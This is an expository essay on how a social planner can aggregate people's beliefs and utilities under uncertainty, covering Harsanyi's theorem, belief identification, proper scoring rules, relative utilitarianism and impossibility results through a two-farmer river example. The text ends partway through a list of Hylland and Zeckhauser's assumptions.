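# How a planner can combine people's beliefs and utilities when they disagree about both

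## What the planner has to combine, and the example used throughout

People can disagree about a public policy because they expect different results, want different things, or both. A planner who has to choose one policy for all of them faces disagreements about facts and values mixed together, and usually sees only which policies each person supports. Economists and decision theorists call this problem preference aggregation under uncertainty. The task is to combine many people's rankings of policies into one when nobody knows for certain what each policy will do.

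Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, use European climate policy as their example. The European Commission has to evaluate a policy for the whole continent, while the French and British governments rely on different forecasts of its effects. The French government might put the probability of 4°C of warming under the policy at 10 to 50 percent, and the British government at 40 to 60 percent. The damage from that warming would also fall unevenly. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, adds the example of AI regulation, where some experts expect large benefits, for instance in medicine, and others fear the loss of jobs or privacy, or even human extinction.

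Economists call the one who must rank policies on everyone's behalf the planner. She may be a person, a council or a machine.

### States, outcomes, policies and models

The standard vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). To introduce it, suppose two farmers, Ana and Ben, live on the same river, Ana upstream and Ben downstream, and the next decade will be either wet or dry.

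A *state* is one way the world may turn out. The example has two states, wet and dry. Exactly one will occur, and no policy affects which one.

An *outcome* is what then happens to everyone. "Ana's fields drain well and Ben's flood" is a single outcome, although the two farmers will have opposite opinions of it.

A *policy* (Savage calls it an "act") assigns an outcome to each state. The planner can do nothing, dig a channel from Ana's land to Ben's, or build a flood barrier. In a wet decade, the channel would drain Ana's fields and flood Ben's. In a dry decade, it would take water that Ana needs and deliver it to Ben. The barrier would protect both farms in a wet decade and be a wasted expense in a dry one.

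A *model* is a probability distribution over the states. With two states, the probability of a wet decade is enough to specify a model. A person's *belief* is the model they hold. Ana gives a wet decade a probability of 0.8, and Ben gives it 0.2.

A person's *utility*, or taste, for an outcome is a number that shows how strongly they favour it. The zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding 10 to all of Ana's utilities, or doubling them all, would not change her choices. In the example, both farmers give doing nothing a utility of zero.

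*Subjective expected utility* puts the pieces together. A person who follows it ranks policies by average utility, weighted by that person's own probabilities. For person *i* and policy *f*, with *p* for probability and *u* for utility, the score is

U_i(f) = Σ_s p_i(s) · u_i(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states *s*. For Ana the channel scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.8. For Ben it scores 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 2, which is also 0.8.

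| Policy | Utilities if wet (Ana, Ben) | Utilities if dry (Ana, Ben) | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel | 2, −4 | −4, 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Barrier | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

Ana ranks the barrier first, then the channel, then doing nothing. Ben ranks the channel first, then doing nothing, then the barrier. Ana and Ben get the same utility from the barrier in each state, so they disagree about it only because they expect different weather. Their interests in the channel conflict in both states, but both prefer it to doing nothing.

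Savage derived probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences among acts, rather than assuming that people have such numbers in their heads. His axioms say that the person can rank any two acts, and does so consistently. If two acts lead to the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to the choice between them (the "sure-thing principle"). And if the person would rather bet on a wet decade than on a dry one, changing the size of the prize does not change that preference. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies these and a few more technical axioms chooses as if maximising subjective expected utility, with a unique probability distribution and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit. The proof needs states that can be subdivided as finely as one likes, for instance by attaching long runs of coin tosses to "wet" and "dry". The river example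 has only two states, so its probabilities and utilities are stipulated.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, solved an easier version of the planner's problem, in which people want different things but agree on all the probabilities. He used the older theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which people choose between *lotteries*, or lists of outcomes with known probabilities. Economists call a situation with known probabilities "risk" and one without them "uncertainty", which Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, illustrate with roulette and a horse race. Savage's theory covers the horse race by giving each bettor their own probabilities.

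Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the planner does too, using her own utility function, and that she is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. The last assumption is a weak form of the *ex ante Pareto principle*, which requires the planner to prefer one policy to another whenever everyone prefers it before the state is known. Harsanyi showed that, under these assumptions, the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant that does not affect any choice. The planner therefore cannot multiply the utilities together or consider only the worst-off person.

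It is not obvious why such mild premises should force her to add. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof for two people that makes the reason visible. Measure each person's utility from 0 (that person's worst outcome) to 1 (the best), and write W(a, b) for the planner's utility when Ana gets *a* and Ben gets *b*. Set W(0, 0) at zero. Now toss a fair coin and compare two lotteries:

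- Matched: heads gives Ana *a* and Ben *b*; tails gives both of them 0.
- Split: heads gives Ana *a* and Ben 0; tails gives Ana 0 and Ben *b*.

Ana has an even chance of *a* or 0 in both lotteries, so she is indifferent between them. Ben has an even chance of *b* or 0 in both, and is indifferent too. The planner must follow them. Since she also maximises expected utility, half of W(a, b) plus half of W(0, 0) has to equal half of W(a, 0) plus half of W(0, b), and therefore

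W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

That gives a sum, but not yet a weighted sum of utilities. To get the weights, we first hold Ben's utility at 0. If an outcome gives Ana utility *a*, then by definition she is indifferent between it and a lottery that gives her best outcome with probability *a* and her worst outcome otherwise. Ben's utility is 0 either way, so the planner is also indifferent, and W(a, 0) equals *a* times W(1, 0). The same argument shows that W(0, b) equals *b* times W(0, 1). The planner's utility is therefore Ana's weight, W(1, 0), times *a* plus Ben's weight, W(0, 1), times *b*.

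The main ethical assumption enters in the comparison of the matched and split lotteries. If *a* and *b* are equal, the matched lottery always leaves Ana and Ben equally well off, while the split lottery always leaves one better off than the other. A planner who cares about equality might well prefer the matched lottery, but Ana and Ben are each indifferent between the two, so the unanimity condition requires her to be indifferent too. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reject the condition even when everyone agrees on all the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato survey a long debate between Harsanyi and egalitarian critics, much of which concerns premises like this one.

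The coin argument also assumes that any result for Ana can occur together with any result for Ben. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's proof relied on the same assumption without stating it. The philosopher Michael Resnik noticed this in 1983, they report, and Harsanyi made the assumption explicit only in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider it harmless in ethics, where we may reason about merely possible cases. The assumption fails in the river example because no policy drains Ana's fields and leaves Ben's unchanged.

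The theorem survives without it. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, sketch a proof that looks for outcomes which everybody regards as equivalent to some mixture of other outcomes. The river example has five outcomes, if "nothing changes" counts as one, and two equivalences tie them together:

- An even chance of the two channel outcomes is worth (2 − 4)/2 = −1 to Ana and (−4 + 2)/2 = −1 to Ben. Both are therefore indifferent between this lottery and a barrier in a dry decade, which is worth −1 to each.
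- A one-in-four chance of the barrier outcome for a wet decade, and otherwise the one for a dry decade, is worth 3/4 − 3/4 = 0 to each. Both are indifferent between this lottery and doing nothing.

By unanimity the planner is indifferent in both cases, so her own five utilities must satisfy the same two equations. If she sets her utility for doing nothing at zero and chooses any utilities for the two channel outcomes, the equations determine her utilities for the two barrier outcomes. Two weights, one on Ana's utilities and one on Ben's, are just enough to reproduce her two free choices. For example, if she gives each channel outcome −2, the equations give the barrier 6 in a wet decade and −2 in a dry one. Adding Ana's and Ben's utilities with a weight of 1 each gives the same numbers.

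### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's premises do not determine the weights. Under the indifference condition alone, Ben's weight could even be negative, and the planner would then count his gain as a loss. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, describes two stronger conditions. If the planner ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. If she also strictly prefers it whenever at least one person does and nobody prefers the other, every weight is positive. In the river example, a lottery with a one-third chance of the wet channel outcome and a two-thirds chance of the dry one is worth 0 to Ben and −2 to Ana. Ben is therefore indifferent between the lottery and doing nothing, while Ana prefers doing nothing. The second condition requires the planner to prefer doing nothing too, so Ana's weight must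 be positive.

That fixes the sign of the weights but not their relative size. Suppose Ben came to share Ana's belief that a wet decade has probability 0.8. The channel would still be worth 0.8 to Ana, but −2.8 to Ben. A planner with equal weights would score it at −2 and prefer to do nothing. A planner who gave Ana more than three and a half times Ben's weight would dig it. Both planners satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises. In the river example, the farmers have equal weight by stipulation, except where the weighting itself is at issue. Equal weights have no definite meaning until the planner has made the two utility scales comparable.

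The utilities in the theorem are numbers that represent people's choices between lotteries, and the economist Amartya Sen objected that they need not measure how well off anyone is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the objection with a utility equal to the square root of well-being. If two people have five units of well-being each, their total utility is about 4.5. If one has ten units and the other none, it is about 3.2. A planner who adds utilities therefore prefers the equal outcome, while a classical utilitarian, who adds well-being, is indifferent because the total is ten in both cases. Sen's point seems right, and it limits how far the theorem can support utilitarianism as a moral doctrine. It matters less for a planner who only wants to respect people's preferences among uncertain prospects.

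### Where the theorem stops

Harsanyi's set-up assumes that all individuals face the same lotteries, and this is the restriction that matters most here. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, find it rather restrictive because much political disagreement is about means. Nearly everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people differ over how to get there.

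Both proofs above depend on the restriction. Ana and Ben were indifferent between the matched and split lotteries because they agreed that heads had a probability of one half. They disagree about the weather. Ana thinks the channel has an 80 percent chance of leaving her fields drained and Ben's flooded, while Ben thinks the chance is 20 percent, so the same policy is a different lottery for each of them.

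So Harsanyi did not consider agreement like theirs on the channel. Under Ana's model the channel leaves Ben 2.8 worse off, and under Ben's model it leaves Ana 2.8 worse off. Both support it because each expects the weather in which the other loses. The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement, in which differences in belief offset differences in taste, *spurious unanimity*.

The farmers have the same utilities for the barrier, so the weights hardly matter, and the utilities add up to 6 if the decade is wet and −2 if it is dry. To decide whether to build it, the planner also needs a probability that the decade will be wet. The barrier scores 4.4 with Ana's probability of 0.8, so the planner should build it, but −0.4 with Ben's 0.2, so she should not. She can use Harsanyi's theorem to combine the farmers' utilities, but not their beliefs.

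### The planner's decisions, in order

The planner first has to measure the farmers' beliefs and utilities. She can see that Ana and Ben both support the channel, but she needs to know how much of each farmer's support comes from beliefs about what will happen and how much from utilities. She also needs the utilities to be on scales that she can sensibly add.

Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, recounts that if the planner keeps Harsanyi's premises but lets beliefs differ, the Pareto principle leads to a *dictator*, a person whose preferences she adopts whatever the others think. If she will not accept a dictator, she has to decide which unanimous preferences bind her. In particular, she has to decide whether people's shared wish for the channel counts for as much as it would if they also shared a forecast. Some answers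 commit her to averaging beliefs as well as utilities, and she should know when she has good reason to do that.

The planner also has to decide how to handle the two probabilities. She can merge 0.8 and 0.2 into one number, using one of several formulas with different properties. Or she can keep a set of models and adopt a rule for choosing when they imply different decisions about the barrier. A harder case is *misspecification*, in which none of the models under consideration is true. Ana and Ben may both be wrong about the river, and the planner then has to decide which model, if any, she can still safely use.

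Finally, once it has rained or stayed dry each year, one farmer's forecast turns out better than the other's. The planner must decide how far to shift weight towards the better forecaster, and whether a good record on the weather should give Ana any more say over whose fields to flood.

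## Measuring beliefs and tastes separately

The planner can't learn that Ana gives a wet decade a probability of 0.8 just by watching her choose between policies, however many choices she makes. In the formula for expected utility, every probability is multiplied by a utility, and choices depend only on the products. Ana would make the same choices if she thought wet and dry equally likely, but whatever happens in a wet decade mattered 1.6 times as much to her as we assumed, and whatever happens in a dry one only 0.4 times as much.

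| Outcome | Belief 0.8, original utilities | Belief 0.5, rescaled utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Channel, wet | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6 |
| Channel, dry | 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8 | 0.5 × (−1.6) = −0.8 |
| Barrier, wet | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.5 × 4.8 = 2.4 |
| Barrier, dry | 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 | 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2 |

The products are the same in every row, so Ana would make the same choices either way. The multipliers are the ratios of the two probabilities, 0.8/0.5 and 0.2/0.5. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows the same construction works for any belief that gives every state a positive probability. Ana's choices alone therefore can't reveal which belief she holds, which decision theorists call the identification problem.

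Ben's choices also fit a belief of 0.5 if we multiply his wet-decade utilities by 0.4 and his dry-decade utilities by 1.6. The two farmers would then share a forecast, and each would still expect to gain 0.8 from the channel. Their agreement on it would be genuine, rather than spurious as it is with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2. The planner cannot tell from their choices between policies whether the agreement is genuine.

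Tsakas (2025) points out in *Belief identification by proxy* that none of this matters if the only goal is to predict what people will choose. But the planner wants to combine Ana's utilities with a probability that may not be Ana's. If the planner evaluates the channel for Ana at a probability of 0.5, she gets −1 with the original utilities and +0.8 with the rescaled ones.

### When utility depends on the state

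The usual solution is to assume that an outcome has the same utility in whichever state it occurs. To apply this assumption, the planner needs an outcome that can occur in both states, which rules out most of the river outcomes but not money. Suppose she promises Ana £100 if the decade is wet, and finds that Ana would just be willing to swap the promise for a lottery ticket with an 80 percent chance of £100 whatever the weather. If £100 is worth the same to Ana in either kind of decade, her probability of a wet one must be 0.8. But she would make the same swap if her probability were 0.5 and money were worth four times as much to her in a wet decade.

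Ana's dread of wet decades doesn't by itself make her beliefs harder to infer. As Tsakas notes, adding a constant to all her utilities in one state leaves the inferred belief unchanged. Inferring her beliefs is harder if a given gain is worth more to her in one state than in the other, which seems likely if a wet decade ruins her crops and leaves her short of cash.

The best-known example comes from letters between the economist Robert Aumann and Savage, and *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops it in detail. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her, and because he is a surgeon, she would like to know what he thinks of her chances. Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and would enjoy any sum of money half as much if she died. An observer would then infer from his bets that he gives her a two-thirds chance of survival. If he would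 not care about money at all after her death, the observer would infer that he is certain she will live. In both cases his preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the observer would have no warning that the inferred belief was wrong.

Savage replied by describing the outcomes more fully, for example as "$50 and the operation has failed". Baccelli objects that Mr Smith would then have to rank impossible acts, such as one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. According to Tsakas, Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". That is harder for a planner than for most people, because a planner has to consider events such as floods, epidemics and wars, which change what money is worth to people.

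### Asking about hypothetical forecasts

Another approach is to ask people what they would want if somebody else supplied the probabilities. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, imagine a football fan who must choose between going to the stadium and watching the game on television at home. Before hearing the weather forecast, the fan can say, "I'll stay at home unless the chance of rain is below 10 percent."

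The planner can similarly ask Ana how high the probability of a wet decade would have to be, in a forecast she trusted completely, for her to want the channel. With utilities of 2 and −4, the answer is two-thirds, since 2/3 × 2 equals 1/3 × 4. With the rescaled utilities of 3.2 and −1.6, it is one-third. Neither answer depends on Ana's own forecast, so the planner has measured only her tastes.

The planner can then work out Ana's belief. Ana's actual choices show that she gives the channel's benefit in a wet decade twice as much weight as its harm in a dry one (1.6 against 0.8). If her answer was two-thirds, the harm is twice as large as the benefit, so she must think a wet decade is four times as likely as a dry one, which means a probability of 0.8. If her answer was one-third, the benefit is twice as large as the harm, so she must think wet and dry decades are equally likely.

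Karni and Schmeidler prove that actual and hypothetical preferences together determine a unique belief if the two agree within each state and the person cares about something in every state. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, also derive beliefs and state-dependent utilities jointly. But their system starts from an arbitrarily chosen auxiliary probability, so it does not guarantee a unique belief, as Karni and Mongin (2000) point out in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*.

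The drawback is that the 1980 theorem uses some preferences between options that no one could actually choose between. The football fan has to compare sitting in the stadium in the rain with watching at home while the sun shines. Karni and Schmeidler concede that it is hard to imagine a real situation involving such a choice. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond choices in some similar way. This is a problem for economists who accept only choices as evidence, but much less of one for a planner, who can hold a hearing and ask people what they prefer. She should worry more that Ana may answer carelessly or say whatever helps her case.

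Two other solutions do not work in the river example. The economist Jacques Drèze showed that choices can reveal beliefs when people have some influence over which state occurs, but neither farmer can influence the weather. Mononen (2025), in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, finds that beliefs and utilities can often be identified for people who depart from expected utility, but Ana and Ben follow it.

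Tsakas has a more promising idea, which is to ask about a *proxy*: something that Ana does not care about once she knows the weather, but that she thinks is connected with it. Suppose scientists measured the ocean temperature at the start of the decade and sealed the result. Everyone knows that the reading is high in half of all decades. The planner asks Ana how likely a high reading is if the decade turns out wet, and how likely if it turns out dry. Say that Ana answers 0.6 and 0.1. Weighted by her probabilities for wet and dry, these answers must average to the known figure of 0.5:

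0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.5, so p = 0.8.

Each question concerns only one kind of decade, so the planner can pay Ana for accurate answers without worrying about how the value of money varies with the weather.

Tsakas admits that this replaces one set of untestable assumptions with another. For instance, Ana must accept the figure of 0.5 and have no private interest in ocean temperatures. But the planner can look for a proxy for which such assumptions are easy to defend, much as econometricians do with instrumental variables. I worry about precision, because if Ana had said 0.55 instead of 0.6, the inferred belief would have been 0.89.

 

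Small mistakes in the answers can therefore produce large errors in the measured belief, and these errors are larger when the proxy is more weakly connected to the weather.

### Paying for honest probabilities

The most direct method is to ask Ana for her probability and pay her according to its accuracy. A *scoring rule* sets the payment for each combination of report and result. A good rule is *strictly proper*, which by the standard definition given in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) means that an honest report has a higher expected payment than any other.

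Not every sensible-looking rule passes. Suppose the planner pays Ana £r if the decade is wet and £(1 − r) if it is dry, where r is the probability of a wet decade that Ana reports. With a belief of 0.8, Ana expects £0.68 from reporting 0.8 and £0.80 from reporting 1, so she will exaggerate. The *quadratic score* corrects this by penalising the square of the error. It pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the decade is wet and 1 − r² if it is dry. Ana's expected payment is then

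0.8 × [1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.2 × [1 − r²] = 0.84 − (r − 0.8)².

She expects 0.84 from an honest report, 0.80 from reporting 1 and 0.75 from reporting 0.5.

This calculation assumes that a pound is worth the same to Ana whatever the weather and however many pounds she already has. Tsakas shows that the quadratic score can elicit the wrong belief if the first assumption fails. If Ana's belief is 0.5 and money is worth four times as much to her in a wet decade, her best report is again 0.8. A scoring rule is a menu of bets on the weather, so it has the same identification problem as any other bet.

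Scoring forecasts also goes wrong when the respondent cares about the policy. Suppose the planner asks the contractor who would build the barrier, and the contractor, like Ben, privately puts the probability of a wet decade at 0.2. The farmers' totals are 6 if wet and −2 if dry, so the planner will build the barrier if the reported probability is above 0.25. Reporting just above 0.25 lowers the contractor's expected score by only about 0.05², or 0.0025. If a perfect forecast earns £1,000, the lie costs the contractor about £2.50. To deter a contractor who stands to make £10,000 from the job, the planner would have to offer about £4 million for a perfect forecast.

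She could instead pay the contractor a share of the farmers' total utility, which Singh and colleagues call a tailored score. Building the barrier when the probability is 0.2 lowers the expected total by 0.4, so the contractor would bear part of the loss. That part would still have to outweigh the profit on the contract. The report affects the payment only through the decision, so the contractor would also have no reason to say 0.2 rather than 0.1.

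It is much easier to ask someone who has no stake, or whose stake matches the planner's. Ben's stake in the barrier matches hers. With utilities of 3 and −1, he too wants it only if the probability is above 0.25, so he has nothing to gain by misleading her if she relies on him alone. If she combines his report with Ana's, he may want to misstate his probability to move the result, which she should consider when choosing a pooling formula.

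### Eliciting a range

Ana may not have a single probability in mind. If she says the chance of a wet decade is between 0.6 and 0.9, her *belief set* contains every model in that range. The planner would like to know the whole range, because it may call for a different policy from a firm forecast of 0.75.

Singh and colleagues prove that no scoring rule of the ordinary kind is strictly proper for belief sets. They require that a forecaster with a range should do at least as well by reporting it as by reporting anything else, at every probability in the range. The trouble with this requirement shows up if we compare two forecasters:

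- One is sure that the probability is 0.6. This forecaster must expect at least as much from reporting 0.6 as from reporting "0.6 to 0.9".
- The other has the range 0.6 to 0.9. Judged at 0.6, this forecaster must expect at least as much from reporting the range as from reporting 0.6.

At a probability of 0.6, the two reports must therefore have the same expected payment. The same reasoning applies to every probability and every range that contains it, including the range from 0 to 1. So a forecaster who honestly reports a precise probability can never expect a higher payment than someone who says that any probability is possible. The only rules that meet the requirement pay the same whatever the forecaster reports, so they give nobody a reason to be honest.

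Singh and colleagues get around this by having the planner announce that she will weight the two ends of the range at random after Ana reports them. The planner then acts on the resulting probability and pays Ana a share of the resulting utility. Since either end might matter, Ana has a reason to report both correctly. If the planner announced that she would use the midpoint, Ana could report 0.75 alone and lose nothing.

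The result would not help much on the river. To distinguish one range from another, the planner needs a decision where the best action is different for each probability, such as how high to build the barrier. With only the three original policies, ranges of 0.05 to 0.15 and 0.1 to 0.2 would both lead her to do nothing, and Ana would earn the same from either report. Singh and colleagues also assume that Ana will use the planner's weights to evaluate her own expected payment. Someone who cannot choose between 0.6 and 0.9 might see no reason to use those weights.

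### Putting utilities on a common scale

Even if the planner knows both farmers' beliefs and utilities, she cannot add the utilities, because each farmer's unit is arbitrary. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 5 doesn't change his choices but can change the planner's. The table shows the expected utilities if she uses a probability of 0.2.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Total | Ben × 5 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
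| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel | −2.8 | 0.8 | −2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Barrier | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1 | −1.2 |

With the original numbers she should do nothing. With Ben's new ones she should dig the channel.

A common remedy is to give each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then add the rescaled utilities. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) is the best-known defence of this method. In the river example, both farmers' utilities run from −4 to 3, so the planner adds 4 to each and divides by 7. If someone has multiplied Ben's utilities by 5, they run from −20 to 15, and rescaling them undoes the change. Relative utilitarianism therefore gives the two farmers' original utilities equal weight, as long as the list contains only those five outcomes.

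The planner has to rescale the utilities of outcomes, not the expected utilities of policies. Ana's expected utilities for the three policies run from 0 to 2.2 and Ben's from −0.2 to 0.8. If the planner rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, Ben's utilities would count 2.2 times as much as Ana's, partly because their weather forecasts differ.

### What justifies the 0–1 scale

The argument starts from the economist Kenneth Arrow's condition of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which society's ranking of two options may depend only on how each person ranks those two. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020), which extends the method to people with different beliefs, gives an example of why one might reject this condition. Two people have opposite favourites, each worth 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. A compromise is worth the same amount to both, between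 0 and 1. If that amount is close to 1, the compromise looks like the best option for society, and if it is close to 0, the worst. Each person's ranking of the three options is the same in both cases, so Arrow's condition requires society's ranking to be the same too.

To tell the two cases apart, the planner must know how strongly people prefer one option to another. Dhillon and Mertens argue that basing such comparisons on preferences requires looking at how people rank the two options against others. They therefore drop the part of Arrow's condition that makes society ignore intensity, keep weakened versions of his other axioms, and show that only relative utilitarianism satisfies the resulting axioms.

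Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same method by a simpler route. They look at the planner's exchange rate between two people: how much of one person's chance of getting their best outcome instead of their worst she would give up to improve the other's chance slightly. They add three axioms to the Pareto principle:

- *Separability*: the exchange rate between Ana and Ben depends only on Ana's and Ben's preferences. The planner cannot give Ben extra weight because his tastes are unusual in the wider population.
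- *Invariance*: the rate does not change if people change their minds only about redundant alternatives, meaning ones that everybody regards as equivalent to some lottery over the others. Together with separability, this stops the planner from giving Ben less weight because she disapproves of his tastes.
- *Anonymity*: the planner treats everyone symmetrically, which makes the exchange rate one to one.

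Börgers and Choo's proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many alternatives as people, so it does not strictly cover a case with two farmers and five outcomes. They present the axioms as a possible description of how a planner behaves and take no position on whether she ought to behave that way.

One moral objection is that the 0–1 scale would give equal weight to the gap between Ben's best and worst outcomes and the gap between Ana's, even if Ben only fished in the river at weekends and Ana's livelihood were at risk. A planner with independent evidence about how much is at stake for each of them would have good reason to use it. The 0–1 scale is most attractive when she has no such evidence or does not trust herself to judge it fairly.

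The method also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose someone adds the compulsory purchase of Ana's farm, which is worth −32 to her and 0 to Ben. Nobody favours it and the planner would never choose it. Yet adding an outcome this bad for Ana widens the range of her utilities to 35, from −32 to 3, while Ben's range is still 7. After rescaling, Ana has less influence, because each of Ben's original units counts five times as much as one of hers. At a probability of 0.2, the planner will now dig the channel, just as she did when we multiplied Ben's utilities by 5.

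The invariance axiom does not prevent this. It would protect Ana from changes to doing nothing or to the barrier in a dry decade, because both farmers consider each of these equivalent to a lottery over other outcomes. But losing her farm is worse for Ana than anything else on the list, so no lottery over the other outcomes is equivalent to it for her. The planner needs a rule for what belongs on the list, and she should settle it before anyone knows which policy it would favour. Otherwise people can change the decision by proposing options they do not want.

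Mistakes about beliefs also affect the scale. If both farmers really believe 0.5 and have the rescaled utilities from the start of this section, Ana's utilities run from −1.6 to 4.8 and Ben's from −1.6 to 3.2. Putting both on a 0-to-1 scale would give Ben's utilities a third more weight than Ana's. The planner therefore has to determine what people believe before putting their tastes on a common scale.

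## Why the planner cannot respect every unanimous preference

Suppose the planner has measured the farmers' beliefs and tastes and put their utilities on a common scale. Ana and Ben each expect to gain 0.8 from the channel, so both prefer it to doing nothing. But their utilities for the channel add up to 2 − 4 = −2 in a wet decade and −4 + 2 = −2 in a dry one. If the planner ranks policies by expected total utility, she has to overrule both farmers, because the channel loses 2 overall whatever probability she gives to a wet decade.

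Unequal weights would remove this conflict. If the planner adopts Ana's probability of 0.8 and gives Ana ten times Ben's weight, the channel scores 10 × 0.8 − 2.8 = 5.2, so the planner, like both farmers, prefers it to doing nothing. The farmers share no other preference among the three policies. But this planner would still override a shared preference between some other policies, as would any planner who gives both farmers some weight.

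### A proof with two bets

The proof needs an outcome that matters only to Ben. Since none of the five river outcomes qualifies, we use a lottery, "Ben's loss", with a two-thirds chance of the channel's wet outcome and a one-third chance of its dry outcome. It is worth 0 to Ana and −2 to Ben. Swapping the two chances gives "Ana's loss", which is worth −2 to Ana and 0 to Ben.

Now compare two policies:

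- Ben's loss occurs if the decade is wet, and nothing happens if it is dry.
- Ben's loss occurs with a chance of 20 percent, whatever the weather.

Ben gives a wet decade a probability of 0.2, so both policies are worth −0.4 to him. Ana doesn't care about either. Since both farmers are indifferent, the planner must be indifferent too. If Ben's loss matters to the planner at all, she must also give a wet decade a probability of 0.2.

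The same comparison with Ana's loss and a chance of 80 percent shows that if Ana's loss matters to the planner, the planner's probability must be 0.8. The planner cannot hold both farmers' beliefs, so she has to disregard one farmer's losses. If she disregards Ben's, she ends up with Ana's utilities and Ana's belief, which makes Ana a dictator.

The planner with weights of ten to one goes wrong here. She believes Ana's forecast, so she thinks Ben's loss is 80 percent likely under the first policy and would rather expose him to a flat 50 percent chance of it. Ben much prefers the first policy, and Ana has no objection to it.

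Nobody could physically build these policies, because in a wet decade they would sometimes have to produce the outcome that the channel produces in a dry one. A planner who will only rank the three real policies could therefore use lopsided weights. But crop insurance works in much the same way as the bets in the proof. It pays one farmer in one kind of weather, and any planner who regulates or subsidises it has to rank policies of this kind.

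Danan and colleagues give a general version of the argument. The planner can mix policies by lot, just as Harsanyi mixed outcomes, so his theorem applies to whole policies. Her score for a policy must be a weighted sum of everyone's expected utilities, apart from a constant. Write θ_i for person *i*'s weight and use the subscript 0 for the planner. If two policies differ only in state *s*, where one leads to outcome *x* and the other to *y*, then

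p_0(s)[u_0(x) − u_0(y)] = Σ_i θ_i p_i(s)[u_i(x) − u_i(y)].

If instead one policy leads to *x* in every state and the other to *y* in every state, beliefs make no difference, and

u_0(x) − u_0(y) = Σ_i θ_i [u_i(x) − u_i(y)].

Multiplying the second equation by p_0(s) and subtracting the first gives

Σ_i θ_i [p_0(s) − p_i(s)][u_i(x) − u_i(y)] = 0.

Now choose *x* and *y* so that only person *i* prefers one to the other. Every other term in the sum is zero, so p_0(s) must equal p_i(s) unless person *i* has no weight. Repeating this for each state and each person shows that the planner must share the belief of everyone she gives positive weight. In a large group, she could still add up the utilities of all the people who hold one particular belief, but she would have to ignore everyone else.

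### How diverse tastes must be

The last step of the proof requires that for each person there are two outcomes, or lotteries over outcomes, between which only that person has a preference. Danan and colleagues call this condition *c-diversity*. It means that nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of other people's plus a constant. The river example satisfies it because only Ben has a preference between Ben's loss and doing nothing, and only Ana has one between Ana's loss and doing nothing.

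The condition is easy to satisfy if outcomes describe what each person receives, such as ten pounds for Ben alone, and people care mainly about their own share. It is much harder when a large population faces a few public outcomes. A group of *n* people needs at least *n* + 1 outcomes, so the five river outcomes are too few for more than four farmers.

When the condition fails, the planner may be able to respect unanimity without a dictator. Suppose two more farmers move to the river. Cora has Ana's utilities but gives a wet decade a probability of 0.2, like Ben. Dev has Ben's utilities but gives a wet decade a probability of 0.8, like Ana. The planner adds up the four expected utilities with equal weights.

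In this sum, Ana's utilities for a wet decade appear twice, multiplied once by Ana's 0.8 and once by Cora's 0.2, for a total of 1. Ben's also get 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and the multipliers for a dry decade are the same. The sum therefore ranks options as expected total utility would if the probability of a wet decade were 0.5. The planner has a belief of her own, respects every unanimous preference and ignores nobody. The channel causes no trouble because Cora and Dev each expect to lose 2.8 from it, so the farmers no longer agree.

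With only Ana and Ben, beliefs and interests are related, because the upstream farmer expects rain and the downstream farmer expects drought. With four farmers, they are unrelated, which makes the impossibility look less general than its usual statement suggests. But the solution disappears if the four farmers' tastes come to differ even slightly in independent ways.

### What Hylland, Zeckhauser and Mongin proved

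Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, consider procedures that turn the beliefs and values of a group's members into one belief and one set of values for the group. They make four assumptions:

- The group's belief depends only on the members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- The procedure for combining beliefs respects unanimity.
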